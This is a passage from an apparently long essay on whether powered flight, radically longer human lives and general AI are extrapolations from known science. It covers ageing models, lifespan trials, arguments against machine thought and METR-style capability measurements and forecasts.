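Newcomb based his mistaken forecast about flight on an argument about size. In McClure's Magazine in 1901, he pointed out that if a flying machine doubles in length, width and height, its weight goes up eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so larger machines should be harder to keep in the air. He expected the first successful machine to carry nothing heavier than an insect, and wrote that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force". Even then, he thought, a machine would carry only its owner.

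The scaling is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the air. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice as large in every direction only has to fly about 41 per cent faster. It needs a better engine for that, but no new force.

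The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, had 47 square metres of wing and moved through the air at nearly 14 metres a second. To stay up, it needed a lift coefficient, C, of about 0.6, which was within the range the brothers had measured in a small wind tunnel in 1901. A Boeing 747 can weigh more than a thousand times as much with only about eleven times the wing area, and it makes up the difference by flying about 18 times as fast.

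In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, Newcomb published a second objection. A flying machine stays up only while it moves, so he asked how the pilot could stop without wrecking it. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal had already made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s and landed safely from nearly all of them before a crash killed him in 1896. His gliders also showed that wings of a manageable size could hold up a man. Powered flight still required a light enough engine and a means of control. The Wrights' engine weighed about 80 kilograms and produced 12 horsepower, and in May 1908 they carried a passenger. Newcomb had treated a difficult engineering requirement as proof that flight was impossible, much as Rutherford did with atomic power.

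### Lists that their authors chose

These lists contain too few impossible things for anyone to work out how often experts tell the possible from the impossible. The RAND organisers asked their science panel for feasible inventions. The weapons panel suggested 58 systems, and the organisers dropped 26 because most members thought them infeasible or ineffective. Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred items contained nothing that clearly needed new physics, and they included the last fifty partly to show how easily anyone could produce such a list. A fair test would mix impossible technologies with merely difficult ones and ask experts to sort them before anyone knew the answers.

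Clarke published his own timetable and also answered RAND's questionnaires, so the fact that both put control of gravity around the middle of this century is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

The forecasts that would need new physics have not strictly failed either. Clarke's date for control of gravity is 24 years away, and if it passes, the forecast can be given a later one. A denial that something is possible is much easier to refute, and a twelve-second flight was enough to refute Newcomb's. Famous mistakes about the possible are therefore mostly denials. Correct denials attract less attention because no event confirms them.

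One surviving list of denials was made before anyone could know whether it was right. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris, tired of the flow of submissions, announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three old ruler-and-compass problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that all three constructions are impossible, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine.

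## Is a much longer human life an extrapolation?

The Paris Academy did not put longer life on its list of hopeless subjects, and physicists have since found no law that rules it out. The second law of thermodynamics does not, though some sceptics think it does. The writer Michael Shermer argues in Scientific American's *Radical Life-Extension Is Not around the Corner* that "entropy will get us in the long run, if not the short". But the second law stops total entropy from falling only in an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. People eat, breathe and give off heat, so, as *How can aging be reversed?* notes, the human body is an open system.

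An open system such as the body can keep its own entropy low by raising the entropy around it. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, which in three days adds roughly as much entropy to the surroundings as 70 kilograms of ice would gain by melting. Repairing the molecular damage of old age would require removing far less entropy than that.

The physicist Peter Hoffmann accepts this point in Nautilus' *Physics Makes Aging Inevitable* (2016) but still expects ageing to be inevitable. Heat constantly jostles and damages the molecules in a cell, and the repair systems depend on one another, so one subtle failure leads to more. This explains well why a body left to itself wears out, but it doesn't rule out repair from outside. Hoffmann himself allows that people could in principle improve the body's repair systems, though he thinks it would take many years.

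### A proof that ageing is inevitable

The most ambitious case for a limit comes from biology. Nelson and Masel (2017), in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging*, argue that every organism made of many cells must age, even if evolution worked perfectly. In their model, each cell has a level of vigour, v, which is how well it functions, and a level of cooperation, c, which is how much of its output goes to the body rather than to itself. Cells compete to survive and multiply to a degree α, and f is a cell's ability to compete. If the number of cells stays constant, the averages change in each time step as follows:

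Δv̄ = (α/f̄) cov(v, f) + damage to v

Δc̄ = (α/f̄) cov(c, f) + damage to c

A bar marks an average over all the cells, and cov, the covariance, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. Both damage terms are negative, because random changes to a cell usually make it worse. Vigorous cells compete well, so the first covariance is positive. Cooperative cells compete badly because they spend resources on the body, so the second covariance is negative. Without competition, sluggish cells accumulate in the body. Competition removes them but lets uncooperative cells spread, and the result is cancer.

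Nelson and Masel also simulated this. When they allowed only the damage that makes cells sluggish, a little competition between cells kept a healthy population going indefinitely. When they added damage that makes cells cancerous, at a hundredth of the rate, competition delayed the decline but could not stop it. The biologist Günter Wagner credits the result with "a law-like certainty" in a commentary quoted in *Forget about major life extension* (Bownds, 2018).

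However, Nelson and Masel write that their model shows only that decline is inevitable, not how large it is, and that the body's defences might slow ageing "perhaps even to negligible rates". A body that took ten thousand years to decline would be consistent with their proof. The physicist Peter Fedichev seized on their admission, Vechnaya Molodost (2017) reports.

Other critics point to organisms that seem not to age. Fight Aging!'s *Theorizing that Aging is an Emergent Property of Cellular Competition* criticizes the paper for ignoring the hydra, a freshwater polyp. Mitteldorf (2017), in *In the press this week*, cites Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that share one root system, and gives its age as 80,000 years. Pando is a weaker example, because its trunks die and new ones replace them, and estimates of its age vary widely. A proof of impossibility does rule out whatever meets its assumptions,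 so Mitteldorf goes too far in claiming that a mathematical model can never prove anything impossible.

Nelson and Masel concede that competition could keep removing damaged cells if undamaged ones kept arriving, but they argue that the stem cells that supply new ones wear out too. That assumption matters a great deal for medicine, because a doctor could in principle grow fresh cells outside the body, check them and put them in. The theorem therefore covers only bodies that have to maintain themselves. In a press statement, the pair said that non-ageing could not be achieved "by natural selection or by anything else", which is a broader claim than their model supports.

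### Animals that live longer than people

Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years. An ocean quahog, a kind of clam, was 507 years old when scientists collected it off Iceland in 2006, judging by the growth rings in its shell. Naked mole-rats are about the size of mice but can live for nearly 40 years, while a laboratory mouse usually dies before it is four. In some hydra species the risk of death stays low and constant with age, and *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research* cites a prediction that at least 5 per cent of them would live past 1,000 years in the laboratory.

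The hydra is a poor model for a person. An adult hydra has at most about 100,000 cells, and its stem cells divide every one to four days, so it constantly rebuilds its whole body. People keep most of their neurons for life and store memories in the connections between them, so replacing a person's brain at that rate would erase their memories.

The bowhead whale shows that a warm-blooded mammal with the same main organs as a human can live two centuries. But a whale has the genes for long life in every cell from the start. A doctor treating a 50-year-old would have to change tens of trillions of cells that developed without those genes, and no animal shows that this can be done.

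Some of the bowhead whale's biology may still transfer to humans. In 2025, biologists at the University of Rochester and their colleagues reported that bowheads make unusually large amounts of CIRBP, a protein that helps repair broken DNA. Human cells repaired their DNA better when the researchers gave them the whale's version of the protein.

A species can also seem not to age because nobody has studied enough old animals. Biologists used to think that turtles barely aged, but *Horizons in the evolution of aging* reports a study that found their survival and reproduction decline with age.

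Bowhead whales show that known physics allows a mammal to live for 200 years. The case for extending an adult human's life that far is weaker, because it rests on the lack of any known conflict with physical law.

### Curing diseases and stopping ageing

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age:

μ(x) = a e^(bx)

Here μ(x) is the yearly risk of death at age x, a sets the overall level of risk, and b sets how fast it rises. In rich countries the risk doubles about every eight years, which makes b about 0.087. The law holds well from about 30 until very old age.

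An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. If doctors halved that risk at every age, a 68-year-old would have the risk that a 60-year-old has now, and people would live about eight years longer. Halving the risk again would add another eight years.

Now suppose doctors stopped the risk of death from rising after age 30. If it stayed at one in a thousand a year, people would live another thousand years on average. About half would die within 693 years, mostly from the accidents and illnesses that kill young adults now.

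The table applies the Gompertz law to people who reach 30 with a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of death. Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, so the second row removes a fifth of the risk at every age.

| Change from age 30 | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None: risk doubles every 8 years | 75 |
| Cure all cancer | 78 |
| Halve every risk | 83 |
| Remove nine-tenths of every risk | 102 |
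| Slow ageing, so that risk doubles every 16 years | 106 |
| Stop ageing, so that risk never rises | About 1,030 |

Curing cancer would add little to life expectancy because the people it saves are mostly old, and something else soon kills them. Medicine has mainly lowered a, the baseline death rate, by preventing or treating one disease after another. Very long lives require lowering b, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age, and no human population has a record of falling b to extrapolate from. Success in lowering a is therefore little evidence that b can be lowered.

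### The record and its ceilings

The first kind has an impressive history. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by a quarter of a year per year for 160 years, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. It repeatedly passed the ceilings that forecasters had announced. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated a limit of 64.75 years, unaware that women's life expectancy in New Zealand was already higher. Oeppen told the Los Angeles Times (*We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*) that there must be a limit somewhere, but that we are "nowhere near it".

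If the line had continued, the record would now be about 90. Life expectancy for women in Japan was 87.1 in 2024, up about 2.5 years since 2000 instead of the nearly six the line predicted. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and his colleagues (2024) studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed in most of them since 1990. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that even in Hong Kong, Olshansky's team expects only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

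The straight-line rise in life expectancy may have been partly an accident. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace has varied with the cause, and was slower when doctors were reducing heart disease than when they were controlling infections. Preventing a baby's death adds about 80 years of life, while preventing an 80-year-old's death adds perhaps ten. Once few children die, preventing child deaths can add little more to life expectancy.

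Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, looked for the same slowdown in people grouped by year of birth. Their measure follows real generations, whereas the usual measure of life expectancy combines one calendar year's death rates at every age into a hypothetical lifetime. In the leading countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Forecasts made with six methods give a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year from 1939 to 2000. At the earlier rate, people born in 1980 would have lived to 100 on average, but no generation reaches that average in any of the forecasts.

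The team also tested its forecasting methods on people born from 1919 to 1938. Some methods were too pessimistic, but in the leading countries that bias was too small to explain the whole slowdown. More than half of the slowdown comes from death rates under the age of five, which are already known, so better forecasts for older ages could not remove it.

Whether the longest individual life can keep getting longer is a separate dispute. The 122-year record belongs to Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997, and nobody since has reached 120. In 2016 three geneticists in New York, Dong, Milholland and Vijg, argued in *Nature* that the maximum had stopped rising in the 1990s and that human life has a natural limit of about 115 years, with rare exceptions. Critics objected that the geneticists had split the data at 1995 after looking at it, and that there were too few deaths at such ages to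 tell a plateau from a slow rise. The geneticists defended the limit in *Dong et al. reply* (2017).

Both sides of the debate over a maximum lifespan may be describing the same odds. The yearly risk of death seems to level off at roughly one in two after about age 105, although records at these ages are sparse and sometimes wrong. At that rate, one in 4,096 people aged 110 would reach 122, and about one in a million would reach 130. No age would be strictly impossible, but the record age would hardly rise.

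*Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites another estimate, based on blood markers, that the body loses its ability to sustain itself between the ages of 120 and 150. All these limits come from people whose ageing has not been treated. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) points out that drugs and diet have raised the maximum lifespan of laboratory animals, so the animals' limits were not fixed.

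### Drugs, reprogrammed cells and human trials

The best-tested drug is rapamycin, which doctors use to stop patients from rejecting transplanted kidneys. It inhibits mTOR, a protein that prompts cells to grow when food is plentiful. The US National Institute on Aging runs a programme that tests such drugs on genetically varied mice in three laboratories at once, which reduces the risk that a result holds only for one strain or one laboratory. In 2009 the programme reported on mice that began eating rapamycin at 600 days old, roughly age 60 in human terms. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males.

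In mice, a higher dose of rapamycin from nine months of age raised median lifespan by 26 per cent in females and 23 per cent in males. With acarbose, a diabetes drug, added, the gains were 28 per cent in females and 34 per cent in males. In 2025 a team led from the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib and raised median lifespan by 35 per cent in females and 27 per cent in males.

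Partial cellular reprogramming is more radical. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that switching on four genes can return an adult mouse cell to an embryo-like state. Leaving them on in a living mouse causes tumours, so researchers switch them on only briefly, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type. In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported giving 124-week-old mice a virus carrying three of the genes, which an antibiotic switched on and off. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, against 8.9 for the controls.

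The company described this as a 109 per cent increase in remaining life. Total lifespan rose by about 7 per cent, from 133 weeks to 142.5. The experiment is still notable because the mice were already very old when treatment began.

Nobody knows how such gains carry over to people. A 20 per cent gain adds about five months to a mouse's life. People would gain 16 years if the percentage carried over, but only five months if the number of months did. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, argues from evolution that the gain from drugs that imitate the effects of eating less would be closer to five months than to 16 years. Experiments on rhesus monkeys have not settled the question. Monkeys on a restricted diet lived longer in a University of Wisconsin study but not in a National Institute on Aging study, which fed its animals differently.

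A trial that measured human lifespan would take decades, so researchers measure other outcomes. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, gave healthy older adults 5 or 10 milligrams of rapamycin a week, or a placebo, and 114 people completed the 48 weeks. The drug did not change the main measure, fat around the internal organs. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. The capsules delivered only about a third as much rapamycin to the blood as commercial tablets, so the effective doses were low.

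Other researchers use "epigenetic clocks", which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. In a Swiss trial of 777 people over 70, also published in 2025, a gram of omega-3 oil a day for three years slowed three such clocks by about three to four months. But in an earlier American trial of about 26,000 people, half of whom took the same daily dose and half a placebo, the oil did not reduce deaths over five years. Slowing a clock may not lengthen life.

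Reprogramming has only just reached human trials. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to test the same three genes in people with glaucoma or a related disease of the optic nerve. Doctors inject the treatment into the eye, and the first trial mainly tests whether it is safe. Success would show that the method can restore some human cells, which is still far from restoring a whole body.

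### Escape velocity

Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, thinks people alive now might live for centuries even if no single treatment stops ageing. He sorts the damage of ageing into seven kinds and proposes a way to repair or bypass each. If the first treatments added 30 per cent to a healthy life, he argues, people would have another 20 years in which researchers could develop better ones, and so on. He concludes that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

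Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of death rises by a factor of e^b with each year of age. If medicine also lowered the risk at every age by a fraction r each year, a person's risk would stay nearly constant when r equals b, or about 8.7 per cent. De Grey puts this "actuarial escape velocity" at about 10 per cent. At slower rates, life expectancy rises by roughly r/b years per year. A 2 per cent annual fall in risk gives 0.23, which is close to Oeppen and Vaupel's line. Escape velocity therefore requires progress about four times as fast as the leading countries managed over 160 years, and the pace could never slacken. Each new treatment would also have to repair damage that appears only at ages nobody had reached before.

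As a sign that the idea was working, De Grey proposed tripling the remaining life of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal span. He thought researchers would probably achieve this within ten years if they received about $100 million a year. They did not get funding on that scale, and 22 years later the published results still fall far short of that goal. The 2009 rapamycin experiment began treating mice at about the age he specified and extended their remaining life by 28 per cent in males and 38 per cent in females. Tripling it would require an increase of 200 per cent.

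Some AI developers now expect much faster progress. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that people might then live to about 150. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. Nearly everyone who dies of old age dies of some disease, so curing all disease would amount to stopping ageing.

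Amodei argues partly from the trend in life expectancy, which roughly doubled in the twentieth century, so he sees a second doubling as more of the same. But much of the first doubling came from preventing child deaths, a gain that can't be repeated once few children die. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 would require either cutting the risk of death at every age by a factor of about 430 or slowing ageing until the risk doubled only about every 31 years. Faster research might achieve the second, but medicine has never slowed ageing in people.

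Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues against Olshansky that past trends reflect medicine that treated the symptoms of ageing, so their slowing is weak evidence about treatments aimed at its causes. That is fair, but by the same reasoning the long rise before the slowdown cannot support a forecast of much longer lives.

Amodei also notes that some drugs lengthen the lives of rats and that some turtles live for 200 years. The drugs are the better evidence, because scientists gave them to adult animals, whereas a turtle inherits its long life.

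## Is general AI an extrapolation?

General AI has a much closer precedent in nature than longer human life does, because human brains already do the full range of human intellectual work. An adult's brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of nature allow a small lump of ordinary matter to prove theorems or plan a business.

The human brain shows only that a brain can think, just as Leonardo's birds showed only that a bird can fly. A brain is living tissue that grows from an embryo and learns for decades, whereas AI developers want the same abilities from a computer. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does when it thinks. Writers on AI often assume this. Carlsmith (2020) grants it at the start of *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

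The best reason to accept the premise comes from physics. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory can solve the equations for ordinary matter to any desired accuracy, drawing random numbers where quantum theory gives only probabilities. If those equations are complete for everyday conditions, as Carroll argues, then a computer could in principle simulate a brain atom by atom. Carroll calls it "very radical" to imagine that understanding life or consciousness will require departures from the Core Theory. Such a simulation would be far too slow to be a practical way to build general AI, but it shows that computers face no barrier in principle.

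Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain would not really think, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. This objection may matter for whether a computer could be conscious, but it matters much less for intellectual work, because a simulated calculation still gives the answer.

### How much computing a brain does

Carlsmith's main method is to count the signals in the brain. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. If a computer needs 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

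In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith says 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. The upper figure is close to a physical ceiling, since under Landauer's limit a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

| Operations per second | Place in Carlsmith's estimate | Hardware that can do it |
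|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of the main range | A gaming laptop |
| 10¹⁵ | Probably enough | One Nvidia H100 chip |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of the main range | About 100 H100s |
| 10²¹ | Very probably enough | About a million H100s |

AI companies now run data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them faster than the H100, so a shortage of raw computing power is no longer a good reason to think general AI is out of reach. But at 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 uses 35 times as much power as the brain.

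The estimate assumes that the right software exists, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. It also leaves out the computation needed for learning. A brain working at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 6 × 10²³ operations by age 20. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or thirty times as many. The comparison is rough because the brain inherits, through evolution, some of what it would otherwise have to learn, but present methods do seem to learn less efficiently than people.

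### Penrose's argument from Gödel

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose argues that no computation can produce human understanding, and that the brain must therefore use physics we have not yet discovered. If he is right, computers cannot reproduce human thought, and general AI needs new physics.

He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It applies to any set of rules, F, that a computer could follow to prove statements about whole numbers, as long as F covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to write a statement, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F could prove G, F would contradict itself, so F cannot prove G. G is therefore true.

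Penrose then supposes that some F captures every method by which mathematicians establish truths. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they can see that F is consistent, and hence that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so F does not capture all their methods. The same reasoning applies to any F, so Penrose concludes that no computer program can capture what mathematicians do.

The weak step is the claim that mathematicians can see that F is consistent. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that nobody could be expected to check the consistency of rules as complicated as a brain's might be. Mathematicians' trust in their own methods gives them reason to think F is consistent only if they know that F describes those methods, and nobody has such a description. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel allowed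 that a machine might match the human mathematical mind without anyone ever being able to know it.

Mathematicians also make mistakes. Gottlob Frege spent years founding arithmetic on axioms that Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 to be contradictory. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent set of rules can prove, but a program that guesses, errs and corrects itself doesn't have to be consistent, as Turing pointed out in the 1940s.

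Penrose replied that mathematicians eventually correct their errors, and he offered a subtler version of his argument in which a mathematician assumes "I am F" and reasons from there. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers showed that thinkers who are certain their own reasoning is sound run into a contradiction whether or not a computer could do that reasoning. The contradiction therefore comes from the certainty and implies nothing about computers. Most logicians who have studied Penrose's argument reject it.

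### Quantum gravity in the brain

Even if the logic worked, Penrose would still need a physical process that no computer can imitate. Known physics doesn't seem to contain one. Quantum effects in neurons would not be enough, because a quantum computer can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could also solve, given enough time.

Penrose looks for the process in quantum measurement. A quantum object can be in a superposition, which combines two states such as being here and being there. Penrose proposes that gravity makes every superposition collapse into one state after a time of about

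τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A superposition of a larger mass collapses sooner. He also suggests that the outcome is neither random nor computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that these collapses happen in microtubules, protein tubes that help give cells their shape. In one of their examples, about 20 billion protein molecules stay in superposition for 25 thousandths of a second.

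In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long such a superposition could last. Ions and water molecules constantly jostle everything in a cell, and each encounter leaves a trace of which state the object is in. This process, called decoherence, destroys the superposition for practical purposes. Tegmark found that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is still more than a hundred billion times too short.

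Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition, with the two states much further apart than the theory requires. They calculated that with the smaller separation it would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Their theory needs hundredths of a second, which they suggested might be possible if ordered water shielded the microtubules. Nobody has observed a superposition lasting that long in a living brain.

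Recent experiments have not filled the gap. In 2020 physicists at the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy looked for the faint radiation that charged particles should give off in the simplest model of collapse by gravity. They saw too little, which rules out that model but not Penrose's own version, which doesn't predict the radiation. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to pass out under an anaesthetic gas. Another group reported the same year that microtubules in solution show a cooperative quantum effect when they emit ultraviolet light. Neither result shows a lasting superposition in a neuron, and even that would not show that the process is uncomputable.

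Even if Penrose's theory were true, general AI would still be possible, because the brain would be a working example. Engineers would have to learn to use the same physics. But quantum theory's probabilities have held in every test, so on present evidence known physics allows general AI.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a different objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking may be computation, but argue that machine learning cannot produce a human-like mind because the search would take too long.

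Van Rooij and colleagues set a generous test, in which a learner can draw any number of examples of situations and how people behave in them. It must then find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds as a person might. The program needs to do this only slightly more often than chance. They prove that a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

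The proof may be correct and still have little bearing on AI. In a reply the same year, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy pointed out that it covers a method that must succeed on any pattern of behaviour. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. Problems that are intractable in general often have manageable cases. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is one such problem, yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

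Children also pose a problem for the theorem, because each one learns to behave like a person from limited experience, with a brain that evolution shaped by trial and error. Language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues can reply that this is imitation over a narrow range of situations, but that is a claim about how good present systems are, and it needs to be tested.

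### What the measurements show

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each task takes them. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for the probability that a system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

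p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how quickly success falls off with task length, and h is the "time horizon", the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about fourteen times in seven years, or once every six months, and the recent pace is closer to once every four months.

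The horizons themselves are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

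Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

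A more serious question is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they come with clear instructions and usually an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, and the gap had been growing.

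METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid gains that are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, but METR's staff found none useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

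The objection that the tasks are artificial applies less to the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as design and data work. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. It still failed most of the projects, but scores on earlier tests of paid work had never risen so much in thirteen months.

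ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to quick learning. Players enter small game-like worlds without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the worlds, and the leading AI systems scored under 1 per cent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

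### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

Early forecasters of general AI were far too optimistic. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

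| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters on the panel Todd joined in August 2025: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
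| Cotra, January 2026: a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours within weeks |

The first row comes from a survey of more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading conferences. The problem AI solved in September 2026 was the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November mathematicians used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of the prime numbers. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of this kind by the end of 2027.

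Todd found that heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and so was the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and estimated that progress was about 65 per cent as fast as they had described, a figure later revised to 75.

AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending in October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026)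 notes that the researchers could rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. But the 1.9 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

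The assessment still changed forecasts within days. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, the gains compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In an earlier model by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a speed-up as large as METR's figures imply had a less than 4 per cent chance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be general AI by any definition.

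Several simple extrapolations support these forecasts, with dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them rely on the same year of unusually fast progress, so they are not independent, and that record is only about as long as the period they forecast.

The group's forecasts have also shifted by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one author's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. The evidence makes general AI within a few years a serious possibility, but whether to expect it in 2027 or 2032 depends heavily on how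 far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work.

### A missing idea and missing physics

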